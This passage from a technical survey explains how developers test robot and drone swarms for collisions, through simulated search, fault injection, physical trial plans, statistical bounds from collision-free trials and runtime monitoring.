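Zou applied evolutionary search to ORCA-3D, the three-dimensional version of the ORCA method described earlier. The simulated drones resembled small delivery drones and had a top speed of 10 m/s. Each encounter had one main drone and between one and ten intruders. Seven numbers described each intruder, including its speed, its direction and how closely it would pass the main drone if neither turned. Zou counted an incident when an intruder was less than 20 m from the main drone both horizontally and vertically.

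The search had two goals, to cause an incident and to use as few drones as possible, because simple encounters are more likely to happen in practice. For the first goal, Zou calculated how far each intruder was from causing an incident:

$$p = \max(0,\, d_H - 20) + \max(0,\, d_V - 20)$$

where $d_H$ and $d_V$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in metres. The encounter's score was $1/(1 + p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest $p$ during the run. If an intruder passes 60 m away at the same height, the score is about 0.02. At 25 m it is 0.17, and below 20 m it is 1.

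Random sampling and evolutionary search had the same number of encounters to work with:

| | Random sampling | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters simulated | 5 × 100,000 | 5 × 100,000 |
| Trials that found an incident | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fewest drones in an incident | None found | 4 |
| Average time per trial | 405 s | 205 s |

After the random runs, Zou judged it very likely that ORCA-3D could handle more than 11 drones. One search then found an incident with only four drones, in which two intruders above the main drone caused it to descend while a third was climbing from below. This was lucky, since two other searches found incidents only with ten or more drones, and another two found none. A developer who had run only one search could easily have concluded that the method was safe.

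The four-drone encounter shows that ORCA-3D does not always keep these drones 20 m apart. It does not show that they would collide, because the search score stops rising once an incident occurs and so does not favour closer approaches. Every intruder started on a course that conflicted with the main drone's, and Zou counted only incidents involving the main drone, so a collision between two intruders would not have counted.

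Someone then has to find out why each incident happened. Zou listed three possible causes: a real weakness in the method, a programming error in the tested version, and an artefact of the simulation. The tested version was a Java translation of the original C++ program, and the two gave nearly identical results on the same examples. Zou therefore considered a real weakness most likely, but left the detailed analysis to later work.

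Developers cannot calculate a failure rate from the number of failures that a search finds. In one of the five searches, 20 of the 27 encounters in the final selection were incidents, but this does not mean that 74% of all encounters end in one, because the search kept those 27 for scoring well. In another experiment, Zou searched for weaknesses in a version of ACAS XU, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and found an encounter that ended in an accident in 99% of its simulated runs. The search did not measure how often aircraft would get into that encounter. Zou therefore recommends evolutionary search for finding faults during development, and other methods when developers need statistical confidence.

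Random sampling gives a rate, but only for the mix of conditions the developers chose. Zou made every number of drones from two to eleven equally likely. Real delivery traffic would probably have far more encounters between two drones than between eleven, so a rate from these runs would not apply to it.

### Fault injection

Developers also need to know what happens when something breaks. They can find out through fault injection, which means deliberately adding a fault to a run, such as lost messages, a position error or a failed wheel.

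The simplest way to simulate lost messages is to delete each one with a fixed probability, but this can understate the danger of radio failures. If drones send five messages a second and each message has a 20% chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is about 0.03%. A radio that cuts out for two seconds in every ten also loses 20% of its messages. During each outage, two drones flying head-on at 8 m/s each close 32 m, which is more than the 26.7 m they need to stop. Simulations should therefore include whole outages as well as scattered losses. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) includes simulated communication failures of 0.5, 1 and 30 seconds that affect every robot at once.

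Random noise in position readings partly cancels out over time, but a constant offset does not. An error can also spread from one robot to others. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes a simulated formation in which one robot intermittently gave false relative positions to a second, and both the second robot and a third left their proper paths.

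A fault in one robot can cause two others to collide. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes simulated cases in which one drone has a false satellite position and two of its neighbours hit each other. One neighbour moves to stay in formation with the faulty drone and crosses the path of the other. A program that measured only distances to the faulty drone would miss this collision.

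To simulate a failed wheel, the program sets the wheel's speed to zero whatever the controller commands. A two-wheeled robot with one locked wheel then drives in circles around that wheel. Neighbours using ORCA still make only half of each avoidance manoeuvre and leave the other half to this robot, so they may not turn far enough.

*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports simulations of 5, 10 and 20 robots in which 20%, 40% or 60% of the swarm developed sensor and motor faults. For one of the two controllers, sensor faults had little effect, because robots could avoid collisions until their sensing range fell almost to zero. That result depends on speed. Two cloakroom robots approaching at top speed need to start braking 2.8 m apart, and their proximity sensors reach 3 m, so with a 10% loss of range they would detect each other too late to stop. Some faults helped the swarm, because robots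 that broke down outside the narrow corridors left more room for the others inside.

### Surrealist

Surrealist, a tool that MazraehKhatiri and colleagues developed, starts from a recorded flight, whereas the scenarios described so far were invented by developers or generated at random. It recreates the flight in simulation and then makes it harder. It was designed for single drones avoiding stationary obstacles, not for swarms.

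The recorded flight took a drone past a cargo container in an empty car park. Surrealist placed a box in the simulation and moved, resized and rotated it until the simulated drone followed nearly the same path as the real one. It kept each change that improved the match, taking larger steps after a series of improvements and smaller ones when progress stopped. From one starting arrangement, this reduced the largest gap between corresponding points on the two paths from 6.87 m to 1.14 m on average. The remaining mismatch was almost as small as the difference between repeated runs of the same simulation.

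A matching flight path doesn't prove that the simulated world is correct. Surrealist produced a different box in each of its ten attempts, although the flight paths were similar. The box's shape and position may therefore be compensating for errors elsewhere, such as those in the simulated drone's sensors. Those errors could reappear once the tool changes the scene.

Surrealist makes a flight harder by changing the obstacles so that the drone passes closer to them. In the published test, the drone began with a safe route around a building that stayed at least 3.36 m away from it. The tool then added a second obstacle and searched for the position that caused the most trouble. In the resulting tests, the drone crashed in an average of 25% of runs and came within 1.5 m of an obstacle in 84%. Reaching these results took about 37 arrangements per search, or roughly four hours of simulation.

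A version for swarms would have to reproduce all the robots' paths together. This is harder because neighbours react to one another, so moving one drone's starting point can change every other path. The second stage's score would be simple, since the smallest separation between any two robots could replace the distance to an obstacle.

In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) applied the tool, previously used on drones, to a walking robot at ANYbotics, a Swiss company that makes four-legged inspection robots. They generated difficult tests for an experimental navigation program, which completed 40.3% of its missions. A newer program completed 71.2% under the same conditions. This comparison is biased towards the newer program because the tests were generated to expose the older one's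 weaknesses. It would be fairer to run both programs on tests generated against each of them, and Khatiri and colleagues did generate a second set against the newer one.

### Measuring the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on real robots. Ligot and Birattari (2022) made the largest measurement of it for swarms in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, along with records of each one's performance on real robots. They then checked, for pairs of controllers, whether the simulator used to design them correctly predicted which would perform better on real robots. It did so for 47% of the 43,520 pairs, slightly worse than chance.

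The prediction errors depended heavily on how the controller was designed. The typical error was about 28% of the real result for controllers written by people, and about five times the real result for neural networks produced by evolutionary methods. These networks had adapted to details of the simulator that real robots do not share. Ligot and Birattari also tested the controllers in a second simulation model with different settings, and its results correctly identified the better controller in 54% of pairs. That is still poor, but it supports an easy precaution, which is that developers should not test a controller only in the simulation they used to tune it.

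The study measured how well swarms completed their missions, so it gives no direct figure for collisions. A simulator might predict separation between robots better or worse than it predicts mission performance. *Comparing simulation and physical kilobots performance in two ant-inspired foraging behaviours* (Ellis, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It compared two ways of finding a target with kilobots, which are 3.3 cm wide and move by vibration. A pair in which one robot led the other was faster than a robot searching alone when tested on real robots, but slower in simulation.

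Other studies found errors that bear directly on collisions:

- Contact. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* reports that robots slid past one another in simulation but got stuck in reality, probably because the simulator did not model friction accurately enough. A simulated pile-up may therefore clear itself when a real one would not.
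- Sensing. The robots in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) could drive at 20 cm/s, but at high speed they did not detect one another in time. The researchers limited them to 9 cm/s, where detection was nearly perfect. They also crashed robots into one another on purpose to set the friction in their simulator.
- Built-in protection. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) describes real robots with a protection layer that prevented contacts the simulation had allowed. The robots turned away or stopped farther apart, which changed how the swarm behaved. Here the simulation predicted more contact than the real robots had.

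Measurements on real robots can make a simulator more accurate. *The Robotarium* reports that its robots moved at 81% to 86% of the expected speed and turned at only 46% of the expected rate. After the simulator was corrected, simulated and real paths differed by 5 mm on average in a test with one set of waypoints. However, this figure is based on the distance from each real position to the nearest point anywhere on the simulated path, so it doesn't reflect timing errors, which can cause collisions even when robots follow the right paths.

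### When the same test gives different results

In detailed simulators, repeating a test often gives different results, even with the same seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) traces the differences to physics calculations, image rendering, programs running at the same time and varying message delays. For example, a robot may turn left instead of right if a busy computer delivers a position report a few milliseconds later.

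*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports inconsistent outcomes in 1% to 5% of simulated tests. The researchers removed those tests from their data, which is reasonable for training a program that selects tests but would be a mistake in collision testing. A scenario that sometimes ends in a collision is dangerous, and the varying result suggests that the robots have little safety margin.

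Developers are less likely to miss a collision if they run each scenario many times. If a scenario ends in a collision 25% of the time, there is a 75% chance that a single run will show no collision, but only about a 6% chance that ten runs will all show none. Developers should report the number of failures out of the number of runs instead of a single pass or fail.

Repeating a test does not resolve differences between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports a lane-keeping program that failed in two simulators and passed in a third on the same road. Agreement between simulators would be more reassuring, although they can share an error.

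### Counterexamples, comparisons and missing effects

Simulation is strongest when it produces a counterexample. One collision that developers can reproduce and explain disproves a claim that a controller always keeps robots apart in the model. Developers can then replay the run, correct the controller and add the scenario to every later test campaign.

Simulation is also good for comparing two versions of a controller, especially if both face the same starting positions, delays and faults, so that neither does better just because its runs were easier. The comparison still needs checking in physical trials, since Ligot and Birattari's results show how often the ranking can change on real robots.

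Developers can also vary one parameter at a time to find out which ones matter most. The typical spacing between the 8 m/s drones described earlier was only about 0.8 m more than the distance they need to stop. Every extra 0.1 s of delay adds 1.6 m to the stopping distance, so an increase of about 0.05 s would use up that margin. The developers of such a swarm would need to measure its message delays to within a few hundredths of a second before trusting the simulated results.

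Running a simulation more times cannot reveal an effect that is missing from the model. If every simulated message arrives, as in the simulator that Phillips and colleagues used for their outdoor drones, a million runs will not produce a collision caused by a lost message. More runs make the estimate for the simulated swarm more precise without bringing it closer to the true value for the real swarm. Developers can correct simulated results statistically if they have matching results from real robots, which must come from physical trials.

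## Physical trials with prescribed conditions, and how many are needed

Trials on real robots can expose errors that simulation misses. In a prescriptive physical trial, the testers set the starting positions, commands, faults and pass criterion beforehand. Two testers might manage only a dozen runs an hour, and a failed run can break a robot.

Developers also run real robots for other purposes, which produce weaker or different evidence. A demonstration shows an audience what a swarm can do. The developers can rehearse it and show only the best run, so a successful demonstration provides little evidence of how often the swarm fails. In an open-ended field trial, the developers watch the robots work in a realistic place. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test, but it is a poor way to compare two controllers because they never face the same conditions. In normal operation, the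 robots work for real users, and any evidence is a by-product.

The term "prescriptive physical trial" is not standard. Phillips and colleagues call their outdoor flights "field experiments", and Abeywickrama and colleagues call their work with real cloakroom robots "experimental validation". *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) classifies tests by where they take place and where the data come from. Field testing takes place where the robots will operate, either on the working robots (online) or on a separate copy of the system (offline). Field-based testing also includes in-house tests that use data from the field, so replaying a recorded near miss in a simulator counts even though no robot moves. All of these labels can apply whether or not the testers fixed the pass criterion before the run.

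### A trial plan for five ground robots

Suppose that developers want to test whether unloaded cloakroom robots keep clear of one another at 0.5 m/s. A plan could have three layouts:

| | Head-on | Crossing | Many-robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Starting positions | 3 m apart, facing each other | 1.5 m from the centre of the room, on paths at right angles | Evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1.4 m, facing the centre |
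| Command | Drive to the other robot's starting position | Drive to a point 1.5 m beyond the centre | Drive to the opposite side of the circle |
| Closing speed if nobody reacts | 1.0 m/s | 0.71 m/s | 0.59 to 0.95 m/s, depending on the pair |
| Fault, in half the runs | One robot's radio goes off after 1 s | Same | Same |
| Time limit | 20 s | 20 s | 60 s |
| Runs | 30 without the fault, 30 with it | Same | Same |

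Prescribed conditions can vary between runs. If the testers repeat exactly the same crossing 30 times, they learn about only one crossing. They can randomly draw a small head start for one robot in each run and write down the list before testing begins. When one robot starts a distance $\delta$ closer to the crossing point and neither reacts, their centres pass $\delta/\sqrt{2}$ apart. The robots touch if this is less than 0.25 m, so any head start up to 0.35 m still puts them on a collision course.

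The radio fault starts when the robots in the head-on layout are about 2.1 m apart, so from then on the other robot has to rely on its cameras and laser sensors. The testers should check the message logs afterwards and void the run if messages from the faulty robot kept arriving, because that means the fault never happened. The AERoS paper by Abeywickrama and colleagues also lists motor faults, which belong in a separate set of runs so that the testers can tell which fault caused a failure.

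The plan needs an abort rule to protect the robots. An outside tracking system measures the separation $s$ between two robots' centres and their closing speed $c$, and stops all the robots when

$$s < 0.25 + 0.1c + \frac{c^2}{4a}$$

The first term is the contact distance in metres. The second is the distance the robots close in the 0.1 s before the stop command takes effect, and the third is their combined braking distance when each decelerates at $a$ = 2 m/s². At a closing speed of 1 m/s, the limit is 0.475 m.

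An abort rule can spoil a trial by stopping the robots before the controller has had enough time to avoid a collision. Developers can prevent this by choosing the pass limit and the abort rule together. If the pass limit is 0.35 m between centres, two robots approaching head-on have already failed if they are still at full speed when 0.475 m apart, because even immediate braking would leave them at most 0.35 m apart. Every abort can therefore count as a failure. When robots swerve past each other, their closing speed drops to zero as they draw level, and the limit decreases too.

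The stop command must not depend on the radio that the testers switch off. Phillips and colleagues gave each drone a second radio only for contact with the ground. Drones also need more caution because they fall when their motors stop. Testers can first fly each encounter with the drones at different heights, so that their paths cross on a map but not in the air.

A run passes if there is no abort, the separation stays above 0.35 m after allowing for measurement error, and every robot arrives within the time limit. The arrival condition could not be met if all the robots had to go to the same point, as in one of the tests by Shibu and colleagues, because only one robot can reach it.

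The testers also need to decide beforehand what makes a run void, such as a tracking failure or a battery below a stated charge. Otherwise they will be tempted to look for a reason to void any run that has a collision. At five minutes a run, including putting the robots back in place, the 180 runs take 15 hours.

### Measuring separation from outside the robots

As in simulation, testers need to measure separation independently of the robots' own position estimates. Indoors, they can use a motion-capture system or calibrated overhead cameras.

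*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the same principle to safety monitors in self-driving cars. The correct answer for each decision must come from a rule that does not use the monitor's own score. Salako and Muhammad also calculate the effect of logging failures without their type, such as a missed danger or a false alarm. Reliability claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to interpret the logs cautiously. Swarm testers should therefore keep every robot's full track as well as the list of passes and failures.

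Independent measurement is harder outdoors. Phillips and colleagues reconstructed their encounters from the drones' own logs and matched them with video from a camera on the ground. The video can confirm that no drones hit each other, but it's much less useful for measuring the distances between them.

If separate recorders log the robots' positions, the recorders' clocks have to agree. When one clock is 0.1 s off, a drone flying at 10 m/s appears up to 1 m from its true position.

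The tracking system must also take samples often enough. Suppose that two samples, taken $\Delta t$ apart, give separations $d_1$ and $d_2$, and that the separation can change no faster than the closing speed $c$. In the worst case it falls at that rate for a time $u$ and then rises at the same rate until the second sample. The two halves meet where

$$d_1 - cu = d_2 - c(\Delta t - u)$$

Solving for $u$ gives a lowest separation of

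$$d_{\text{low}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 - c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

Between two consecutive samples, the robots' separation can fall below the lower sample by at most $c\,\Delta t/2$, where $c$ is their maximum closing speed. This maximum occurs when the two samples are equal. Two robots driving at 2 m/s each can close at 4 m/s, so the error is at most $2\,\Delta t$ metres. Keeping the error within 5 cm requires 40 samples a second. At one sample a second, it could reach 2 m.

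Testers who want to catch collisions should use this cautious limit, because robots reverse direction almost instantly when they hit each other and bounce, which is the worst case in the derivation. The limit seems stricter than necessary for robots that pass each other smoothly. If two robots pass 0.3 m apart on straight paths at a relative speed of 4 m/s, sampling 40 times a second overestimates their minimum separation by at most about 4 mm.

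In the trial plan above, the highest closing speed is 1 m/s, so taking 100 samples a second keeps the sampling error to at most 5 mm. If the tracker places each robot to within 5 mm, that adds up to another 10 mm, so the measured separation must stay above 0.365 m. For the drones flown by Phillips and colleagues, satellite positions arrived eight times a second and the highest closing speed was 20 m/s, so the sampling error was up to 1.25 m, on top of the error in each position.

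### Forced encounters

Robots in a swarm are usually in no danger of colliding, so testers may wait a long time for a conflict to arise by chance. In a forced encounter, testers put robots on conflicting courses, as all three layouts in the trial plan do. Phillips and colleagues did the same outdoors by sending their drones to a single meeting point, and they report that the drones detected all 140 attempts to force a collision.

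Forced encounters also make it clear what the controller prevented, because robots in the head-on layout would certainly have collided if they had not braked. In ordinary operation, as Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking does not necessarily show that braking was needed, since the robots might have missed each other anyway.

However, success in forced encounters is not a collision rate for ordinary operation. That rate depends on how often each kind of encounter happens:

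$$\lambda = \sum_k f_k\, p_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the number of encounters of type $k$ per hour, and $p_k$ is the probability that one of them ends in a collision. Forced encounters provide evidence about $p_k$ only. If 1% of head-on encounters end in a collision and the swarm has two such encounters an hour, a collision happens every 50 hours on average. With the same controller in a crowded room, where the swarm has 60 an hour, a collision happens every 100 minutes on average.

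The probability may also differ in ordinary operation. In a forced encounter, the robots start at rest on a clear floor, usually with charged batteries. In a working cloakroom, a robot may meet a neighbour halfway through a turn, while already avoiding someone else. But many ordinary encounters are milder than five robots converging on one spot. To turn trial results into a rate, developers need to record ordinary operation with an independent tracker, count the encounters of each type, and check that the trials include every common type.

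### What a series of clean trials can prove

Suppose that each trial ends in a collision with probability $p$, whatever happened in the others. The chance of $n$ trials without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For more than about 20 trials, this is close to $3/n$.

| Trials without a collision | 95% upper bound on collision probability |
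|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that the 95% means a system whose true probability is worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the swarm has a 95% probability of being better than the bound. That probability would depend on what the developers knew before testing.

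The trial plan has 30 runs in each of six conditions. Even if no run had a collision, the collision probability in any one condition could still be as high as 9.5%. Pooling all 180 runs lowers this upper bound to 1.7%, but only for an equal mix of the six conditions. A controller could meet the pooled bound and still fail one time in 12 when a radio is off in the many-robot layout, provided it never failed in the other conditions.

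Continuous running calls for a rate instead of a probability per trial. If collisions happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in a time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

Showing that a swarm has fewer than one high-impact collision a day, as the AERoS paper requires, therefore takes about three days of running without one. Abeywickrama and colleagues gave each cloakroom simulation 200 s, with 1,000 low-fidelity runs and ten high-fidelity ones. The study did not count collisions, but the run lengths alone limit what it could have shown:

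| Running time, had no collisions occurred | 95% upper bound on collisions per 24-hour day |
|---|---|
| 5 runs of 200 s | 259 |
| 10 runs of 200 s | 129 |
| 1,000 runs of 200 s | 1.3 |
| 3 days | 1.0 |

Even the 1,000 runs are about 300 too few, and any bound they gave would apply only to the simulated swarm. On real robots, 1,000 runs of this length would take 56 hours of driving, plus the time to reset the room. Small drones that can stay up for 10 minutes would need 432 flights by the whole swarm to reach three days in the air.

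A swarm needs to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. One that averages a collision every two days meets the limit of one a day but has only a 22% chance of getting through three days without a collision. For a 90% chance, it can average no more than one in 28 days. Developers who expect an occasional collision should plan a longer test, because a test that allows one collision has to last 4.7 days to support the same bound.

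Testers also have to fix the length of the trial in advance. If they restart the clock after each collision and continue until they get three days in a row without one, every swarm will eventually pass, however bad it is. Restarting is legitimate only when the developers have changed the controller, because the earlier results then come from a different program.

### Why trials cannot detect an increase of 0.1%

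The AERoS paper also asks that faults should raise the number of high-impact collisions by less than 0.1%. To check this, testers would compare two equally long periods, one with the faults and one without. If the expected number of collisions is $\mu$ without faults and $1.001\mu$ with them, the expected difference is $0.001\mu$. Random variation in the difference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2\mu}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the difference must be about 2.49 standard deviations:

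$$0.001\mu = 2.49\sqrt{2\mu} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu \approx 12.4 \text{ million}$$

The testers would need more than 12 million collisions in each condition. At one collision every two days, collecting them would take about 68,000 years per condition. No physical trial can verify this requirement, and a swarm that collided often enough to make the test practical would fail the other requirements.

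Larger effects are easier to detect: by the same calculation, a doubling of the rate requires about 19 collisions in the period without faults. Comparing the smallest separation in each run, instead of counting collisions, makes detection easier still. If this separation varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 cm, about 80 runs in each condition are enough to detect a fault that reduces the average by 2 cm. Such a reduction would be a useful warning, although a change in the average does not show how the worst runs changed.

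### When trials are not independent

The formulas for clean trials assume that trials are independent given $p$. Real trials often break this assumption. All the robots run the same software, so if a particular sequence of messages makes one turn the wrong way, it will do the same to the others. Repeating a run under nearly identical conditions mostly repeats the same test.

Trials flown on the same day share much the same weather. Suppose a drone controller always fails in strong gusts, which occur on one day in five. If the testers fly all their trials on one day, they have an 80% chance of missing the failure, whether they fly ten trials or a thousand. With one trial on each of 14 randomly chosen days, the chance of missing it is about 4%.

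Battery charge has a similar effect. If the team charges every robot in the morning and runs all the head-on trials before the many-robot trials, the robots will have more charge in the head-on trials. Mixing the order of the runs prevents this. The pairs of robots within a run depend on one another, so a five-robot run without a collision counts as one clean trial, even though it contains ten pairs.

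Salako and Zhao measure the effect of dependence with a model that has two parameters. The first, $x$, is the probability that any given test fails. The second, $\lambda$ (here a probability, not a collision rate), is the chance that a failure follows another failure. The chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

When $\lambda = x$, the trials are independent and the chance of passing $n$ of them is $(1-x)^n$. If $x$ is 5%, a swarm has just under a 5% chance of passing 59 trials. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, so that failures come in long clusters, the same swarm passes 59 trials 70% of the time, and the testers would need about 560 clean trials to bring that chance below 5%. When $\lambda = 1$, the chance of passing is $1-x$ for any number of trials, so trials after the first provide no further evidence.

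Salako and Zhao also show that a long series of successes can reduce an assessor's confidence. In their examples, an assessor allows a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated and takes the most pessimistic view consistent with that doubt. Confidence rises with each success at first, then peaks and falls towards zero. This is reasonable, because after a very long perfect record an assessor may start to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the equipment is missing failures. For a swarm, the remedy is to check the measurement and vary the conditions. Testers could, for instance, push two robots together by hand and see whether the tracker reports a contact.

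According to Salako and Zhao, independence is a reasonable assumption when the occasions for testing are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Testers can come closer to these conditions by restarting the software before each run, swapping robots and batteries, and spreading the trials over several days.

### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much we can learn from watching a system work perfectly. Their main example was civil aircraft, where the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours.

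They begin with an assessor who has no useful prior knowledge and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the assessor's probability distribution for the rate $\lambda$ is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of another $t$ hours without a failure is then

$$R(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

For $t = t_0$ this is one half, so the system has an even chance of running as long again without failing. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore take a billion failure-free hours of testing. For the swarm that has just completed three days without a collision, the formula gives an even chance of three more collision-free days and a 9% chance of a collision-free month.

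Starting with a more favourable opinion of the system helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing, that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. The assessor must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the conclusion comes almost entirely from the prior belief.

They find similar limits in other kinds of evidence. If a development method has produced $n$ systems and all of them succeeded, then with no other information, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For a company whose last five swarms all met their collision requirement, that probability is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance that the next swarm won't meet it. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but they judge it nowhere near strong enough for the aircraft requirement.

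Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time.

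Part of their argument is specific to software. An engineer can load a beam well beyond its expected weight and reasonably infer that it will hold a lighter load. Software usually fails because of an unlucky combination of events, so testers have no single stress to increase. A robot swarm can fail in both ways. If robots pass a head-on trial at 0.7 m/s with plenty of room to spare, that is good evidence that their brakes and tyres can cope at 0.5 m/s, but much weaker evidence that the controller will correctly handle a message that arrives at an awkward moment.

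In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the paper after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini explain that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can feasibly do. Some readers had taken the paper to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini also note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are correct.

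Their argument therefore doesn't rule out testing a cloakroom swarm against a limit of one collision a day, because that test takes days. It matters much more for drones above a crowd. If the limit were one collision in a million hours, the $3/t$ rule would require three million hours without a collision, or about 340 years of continuous flight by one swarm. Similarly, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but notes how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

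### Using evidence from before the trials

Before a swarm's first physical trial, its developers have usually simulated it, analysed its code and perhaps operated an earlier version. Bayesian methods combine what they learned with the trial results, but the usual form requires a complete probability distribution for the collision probability, and few developers could justify every detail of one.

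*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then considers every distribution consistent with those beliefs and reports the worst result.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that the developers are confident to degree $\theta$ that the collision probability per encounter is at most $\varepsilon$, and they want to show that it is at most a larger value $b$. The worst distribution puts all the favourable belief exactly at $\varepsilon$ and all the rest just above $b$, where it is hardest to tell apart from an acceptable value. After $n$ clean trials, their confidence in the claim is at least

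$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

If they start out 80% confident that the probability is at most 0.1%, they need 53 clean trials to be 95% confident that it is at most 3%. The formula without prior evidence requires 99. If they start out only 50% confident, they need 100, so their prior evidence has saved them nothing. (The two kinds of 95% have different meanings, so this comparison is only a rough guide.)

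Prior evidence can also come from the same robots working somewhere else. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated safely through autumn and winter and will now operate in spring and summer. In its numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one. A record of 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replaces about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. More winter driving adds very little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two seasons are comparable.

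This method would suit a swarm moving from a crowded room to an emptier one with the same floor. It would not help developers who have tested drones in a sports hall and want to fly them in wind, because they have no reason to think the new conditions are at least as safe.

These methods are consistent with the argument of Littlewood and Strigini, who also used Bayesian reasoning. They accepted that strong prior evidence would support strong claims, but doubted that such evidence existed for the most demanding requirements. At the modest levels in the example above, starting out 80% confident may well be reasonable, and it halves the number of trials. But the developers have to justify the 80%. If it comes from simulation, they need to show that their simulator predicts separation on real robots. Swarm simulators have a poor record of predicting mission performance, which is a reason to be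 careful. The calculation still assumes that trials are independent, and Salako and Muhammad warn that even small departures from independence can have a large effect.

Another response is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues this for new aircraft. Test flights cannot justify confidence in a whole fleet over its lifetime, but together with other evidence they may justify confidence in a small fleet for its first six months. If no failures occur in that time, those six months support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

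If the only evidence for a swarm's safety is the time $t_0$ it has run without a collision, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without one is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. To keep a 90% chance that the next stage will be free of collisions, the operator can make it at most one ninth as long as the clean time so far, so nine clean days allow a stage of one day. Seven such stages roughly double the total running time, but the chance of completing all seven without a collision is only 48%. Working in stages lets the operator start with a few slow robots in an empty room, so that the first collision does little harm and comes before the swarm is working among people. It does not make a collision less likely over the whole period.

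## Monitoring robots while they operate

No matter how many trials a swarm passes, it will later encounter combinations of positions, messages and faults that nobody tested. A runtime monitor can still check these because it observes the robots while they operate. The study of such monitors is called runtime verification. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, places it between testing and formal verification. Like formal verification, it checks a precisely stated property, but only for the current run.

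Some monitors only record violations. If two cloakroom robots must keep their centres at least 0.35 m apart, a recording monitor logs the time and the robots involved whenever they come closer. A predictive monitor raises an alarm when the robots could break the limit within the next few seconds, and the alarm triggers a fallback action such as braking. A safety filter corrects unsafe commands before they reach the motors, so it needs no alarm.

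A recording monitor cannot prevent the violation it reports, but developers can run it on old log files as well as live data. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues analysed flight logs for a family of unmanned aircraft at the German Aerospace Center, the largest weighing up to 85 kg, and also ran monitors on a flight computer on a test rig. A monitor reading a log can jump backwards and forwards in it, while a live monitor has to work with the data that has arrived so far, in a fixed amount of memory.

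Developers also have to decide where the monitor runs. On the robot's main computer, it gets data quickly and shares a clock with the controller, but Schirmer points out that a failure in one can affect the other. Running the monitor on a separate computer avoids this, but gives it access to less of the robot's internal data and requires the clocks to be synchronised.

### From measurement to fallback action

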